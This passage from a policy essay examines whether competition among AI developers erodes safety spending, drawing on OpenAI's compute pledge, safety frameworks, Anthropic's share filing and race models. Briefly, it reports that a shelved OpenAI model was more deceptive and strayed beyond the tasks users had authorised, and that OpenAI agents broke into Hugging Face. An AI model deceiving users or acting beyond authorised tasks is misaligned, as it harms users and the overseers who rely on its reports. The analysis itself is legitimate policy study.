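Outside estimates suggest the totals are small. In a 2025 analysis of the field's growth, Stephen McAleese estimated that about 600 people worldwide worked full time on technical AI safety. Anthropic alone had 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to Nolan. The two figures are a year apart, and McAleese's estimate depends on who counts as a safety researcher. In 2024 Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers called on large technology companies to put at least a third of their AI research budgets into safety and ethical use,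 but nobody outside the companies can check how far short of that they fall.

Large promises can also be vague. In October 2025, the foundation that controls OpenAI committed $25 billion to curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI, but it didn't say how it would divide the money between the two.

OpenAI's best-known promise was more specific. In July 2023, it promised 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to a new team working on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The team's leaders, Jan Leike and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his researchers had sometimes struggled to get computing power. *Fortune* then reported, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's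 requests for computing power and had never given it anything close to 20 percent.

The pledge was also less generous than it sounded, because it covered only the computing power OpenAI had in 2023. If a company's computing power doubles every year, a fifth of what it started with is only slightly more than 1 percent of its total after four years. Still, people could tell that OpenAI had broken its promise because it had named a number, a risk that a developer avoids by promising only a substantial fraction of its computing power.

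Safety investment also includes time for testing. OpenAI tested GPT-4 for more than six months before releasing it in 2023. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving some staff and outside testers only days to evaluate its newest models. OpenAI answered that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation. That could be true, since computers can run many tests quickly, but people still need time to think of dangers that no existing test covers.

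### Promises that depend on rivals

Developers have made allowances for competition in their own safety frameworks. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it added that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

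Anthropic had already reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a careless rival had created so much danger that Anthropic's own models would add little, and it promised to press the US government for regulation in that case. It went further in February 2026, *Time* reported. Earlier versions of its framework had committed it to stop training more capable models if its safeguards couldn't keep up. The new version separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and promised to delay development only if Anthropic was ahead in the race and its leaders thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

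There is a reasonable case for such clauses when the danger is misuse, because if terrorists can already get help with a weapon from one company's model, restricting a second model that gives the same help achieves little. The case is much weaker for loss of control, because a second badly aligned model adds another chance for something to go wrong, whatever the first one does. The clauses could also lead several companies to loosen their safeguards at once after a single reckless release, much as the players in the experiment copied each other's unsafe choices.

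The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause, asks a panel of experts to grade developers on safety. In its index of December 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The other five companies (Meta, xAI and three Chinese developers) got grades in the D range. No company scored above a D for its plans to keep control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

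The companies with the most advanced models got the best grades. Armstrong and colleagues' model would predict this, because a lead lets a company invest more in safety. The same pattern would also appear if companies that care more about safety publish more, since the graders rely heavily on what companies disclose. Meta and xAI had enormous sums to spend, so their low grades suggest that having money isn't enough to make a company careful.

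### A model that OpenAI held back

The strongest recent evidence on the other side comes from OpenAI. On 28 September 2026 Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the *Journal*, it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised.

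OpenAI had already paid to build the model, yet it gave up whatever the model would have earned. A simple race to the bottom can't explain that choice. The company has since said that stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

But the decision may also have made commercial sense. Businesses pay for AI agents that do what they are told, so an agent that deceives its users is a poor product as well as a dangerous one. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face two months earlier, and a second scandal could have driven away customers or led to new laws. The delay was also short, since OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The case shows that a developer will hold back a model when the faults are visible and the wait lasts weeks, but nobody has yet seen what a leading developer would do if safety required a year's delay.

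Waiting may also have been much easier for OpenAI than it would have been for a company that had just fallen behind. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic struggled against OpenAI and others between July and September, partly because OpenAI's models were impressive.

### What Anthropic told the stock market

Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public tests whether a developer can take large amounts of outside money and still put safety first. In its filing, the company reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, one of the largest half-year losses any company has recorded. Nolan explains that $72.4 billion of this was an accounting charge, which arose because Anthropic had borrowed money through notes that convert into shares, and the notes rose in value as the company did.

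Anthropic's business itself was close to breaking even, with an operating loss of $693 million, down from $2.1 billion a year earlier. Its operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used. Mowshowitz calculates that the company had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion of it. So the headline loss did not pressure Anthropic to cut safety, and the company could easily afford a much larger safety budget.

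Anthropic's computing commitments are a more likely source of pressure. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that the filing lists $417 billion in future leases for computing power and infrastructure. Mowshowitz puts the company's total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic's revenue from July to September was $16.8 billion, and at that rate the leases alone would take more than six years of revenue. The company has to keep growing quickly to pay for these commitments, which makes it expensive to fall behind a rival.

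A developer that slows its capability research can use the freed computing power to serve customers, as Gan points out, so it might even earn more in the short run. Later, though, it could lose customers to a rival with a better model.

Anthropic's ordinary shareholders will have little power to demand that the company move faster. Lichtenberg (2026) notes in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the company has five classes of stock and is selling only one to the public. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, elects a majority of the board. On most other matters, a single share held by the seven co-founders'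 company carries 50.1 percent of the votes.

This protects Anthropic's leaders if they want to be careful, but it doesn't require them to be. Mowshowitz points out that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them, and he thinks the trust looks more like an ordinary governance body than one that protects AI safety. The founders and employees both have money at stake, and employees with shares will see the price every day. The founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, which weakens their personal reason to race, but they may still want to have as much as possible to give.

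### Slow down together or alone?

In September 2026, Dario Amodei called on the industry to improve its models' capabilities more slowly. He writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that he had become convinced over the previous few months that spending on safety was no longer enough, because risk prevention needed time to catch up. Sam Altman agreed within hours. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) reports him saying that "we need to pace the frontier" and that OpenAI would match Amodei's commitment to let independent evaluators work inside the company with employee-like access. Gulf News' *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree* reports that Elon Musk also supported the call.

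Altman matched a promise about evaluators that did not address the speed of development. The White House Accord that the companies signed later that month also requires audits but does not limit how fast they develop AI. Gan concludes that the Accord would not slow the race in his model.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, sets out principles for legislation and steps that Anthropic is taking voluntarily. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and slower frontier development in general.

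The speed limit Anthropic is asking for conflicts with what it has told investors. In Mowshowitz's reading of the share filing, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve itself, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. The two positions are consistent only if a law restricts every company.

One reply is that Anthropic should slow down first. In September 2025 the activist Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside its San Francisco offices to demand that it stop. Amodei answers such demands in his essay by arguing that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or place the technology "in the hands of authoritarian powers".

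Gan's model gives a rough estimate of how much one company could reduce risk by slowing down on its own. If one of his three developers slowed to the pace that would be best for all three, its rivals would slow down too, but only from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power. The overall risk would fall from 75 to 57 percent. Gan stresses that this is only 27 percent of the reduction a common rule would achieve, but 18 percentage points is still a very large cut by ordinary standards of public safety.

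The company's chance of winning the prize would also fall sharply, from one in three to about 1 percent by a rough calculation from Gan's formulas. A more moderate slowdown looks much better. If the company cut its capability research from 50 to 10 percent of its computing power, the risk would fall to 68 percent and its chance of winning to about 20 percent. Its expected payoff would hardly change, because it would be more likely to survive and enjoy what it earned. At a lower starting risk, survival would improve by less, and slowing down would probably be less worthwhile for the company.

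In Gan's model all developers are identical, so it leaves out Anthropic's main reason for staying in the race, which is the belief that it is more careful than the others. If that is true, the developers left after Anthropic quit could be more dangerous than those in the model. But Anthropic can't expect outsiders to take its word for this, and partial restraint would give them some evidence of its care. The strong argument against leaving the race alone becomes weaker when slowing down means giving up only a few months.

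In Gan's model, a voluntary pledge to slow down together wouldn't hold, because each company would gain by secretly speeding up again. Competitors who agree to limit their research may also violate competition law, which is meant to stop companies from agreeing not to compete. Both problems are reasons for a government to set the pace, as Amodei now proposes.

### Does the message itself change what firms spend?

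All of this evidence is about competition, and none of it shows that a developer spends less on safety because somebody described AI as an opportunity. The race models take the prize as given and don't include who described it or how. In the experiment, every pair played under the same competitive rules, and nobody tested whether a different description of the prize would make players more reckless. The warning from Rendall and colleagues that racers could neglect safety is plausible, but a company with a close rival would be under pressure to cut corners even if nobody talked about a race.

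OpenAI's history does not clearly show that presenting AI as an opportunity leads a firm to invest less in safety. In 2023, the company often spoke of extinction and promised a fifth of its computing power to safety. By 2025, it was promising growth and reindustrialisation, and had reportedly cut its testing time. But it had failed to deliver the promised computing power before its message changed, and competition alone could explain the shorter tests, because OpenAI had more and closer rivals by 2025.

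Amodei's essays count against the simplest version of the theory, because they show that a chief executive can believe in the opportunity and still want to go slower. He opens the first by predicting that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years and create a world of abundance, and then asks for a slowdown. Mowshowitz finds these openings frustrating because he thinks Amodei asserts that AI will turn out well without arguing for it.

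The same essay also contains the closest thing to direct evidence of an effect. Amodei gives both the cost-of-delay argument and the race argument in a single sentence explaining why Anthropic builds dangerous technology. A company that rejected both would have much less reason to keep building. However, the arguments may be rationalizations, since Anthropic also has investors, staff and huge leases that depend on it continuing.

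Helping companies raise money is still the most plausible way that framing AI as an opportunity could increase safety spending. Promises like the "age of miracles" in Anthropic's filing may attract investors. But Anthropic's revenue rose more than thirteenfold in a year, and investors would have noticed that growth without such promises.

To test part of this directly, researchers could tell some managers or investors that the first company to build superintelligence will take nearly everything, tell others that several companies will share the gains, and ask both groups to divide a budget between speed and safety. If developers also published their safety spending every quarter, researchers could see whether it changes with what the companies promise or with how close their rivals are.
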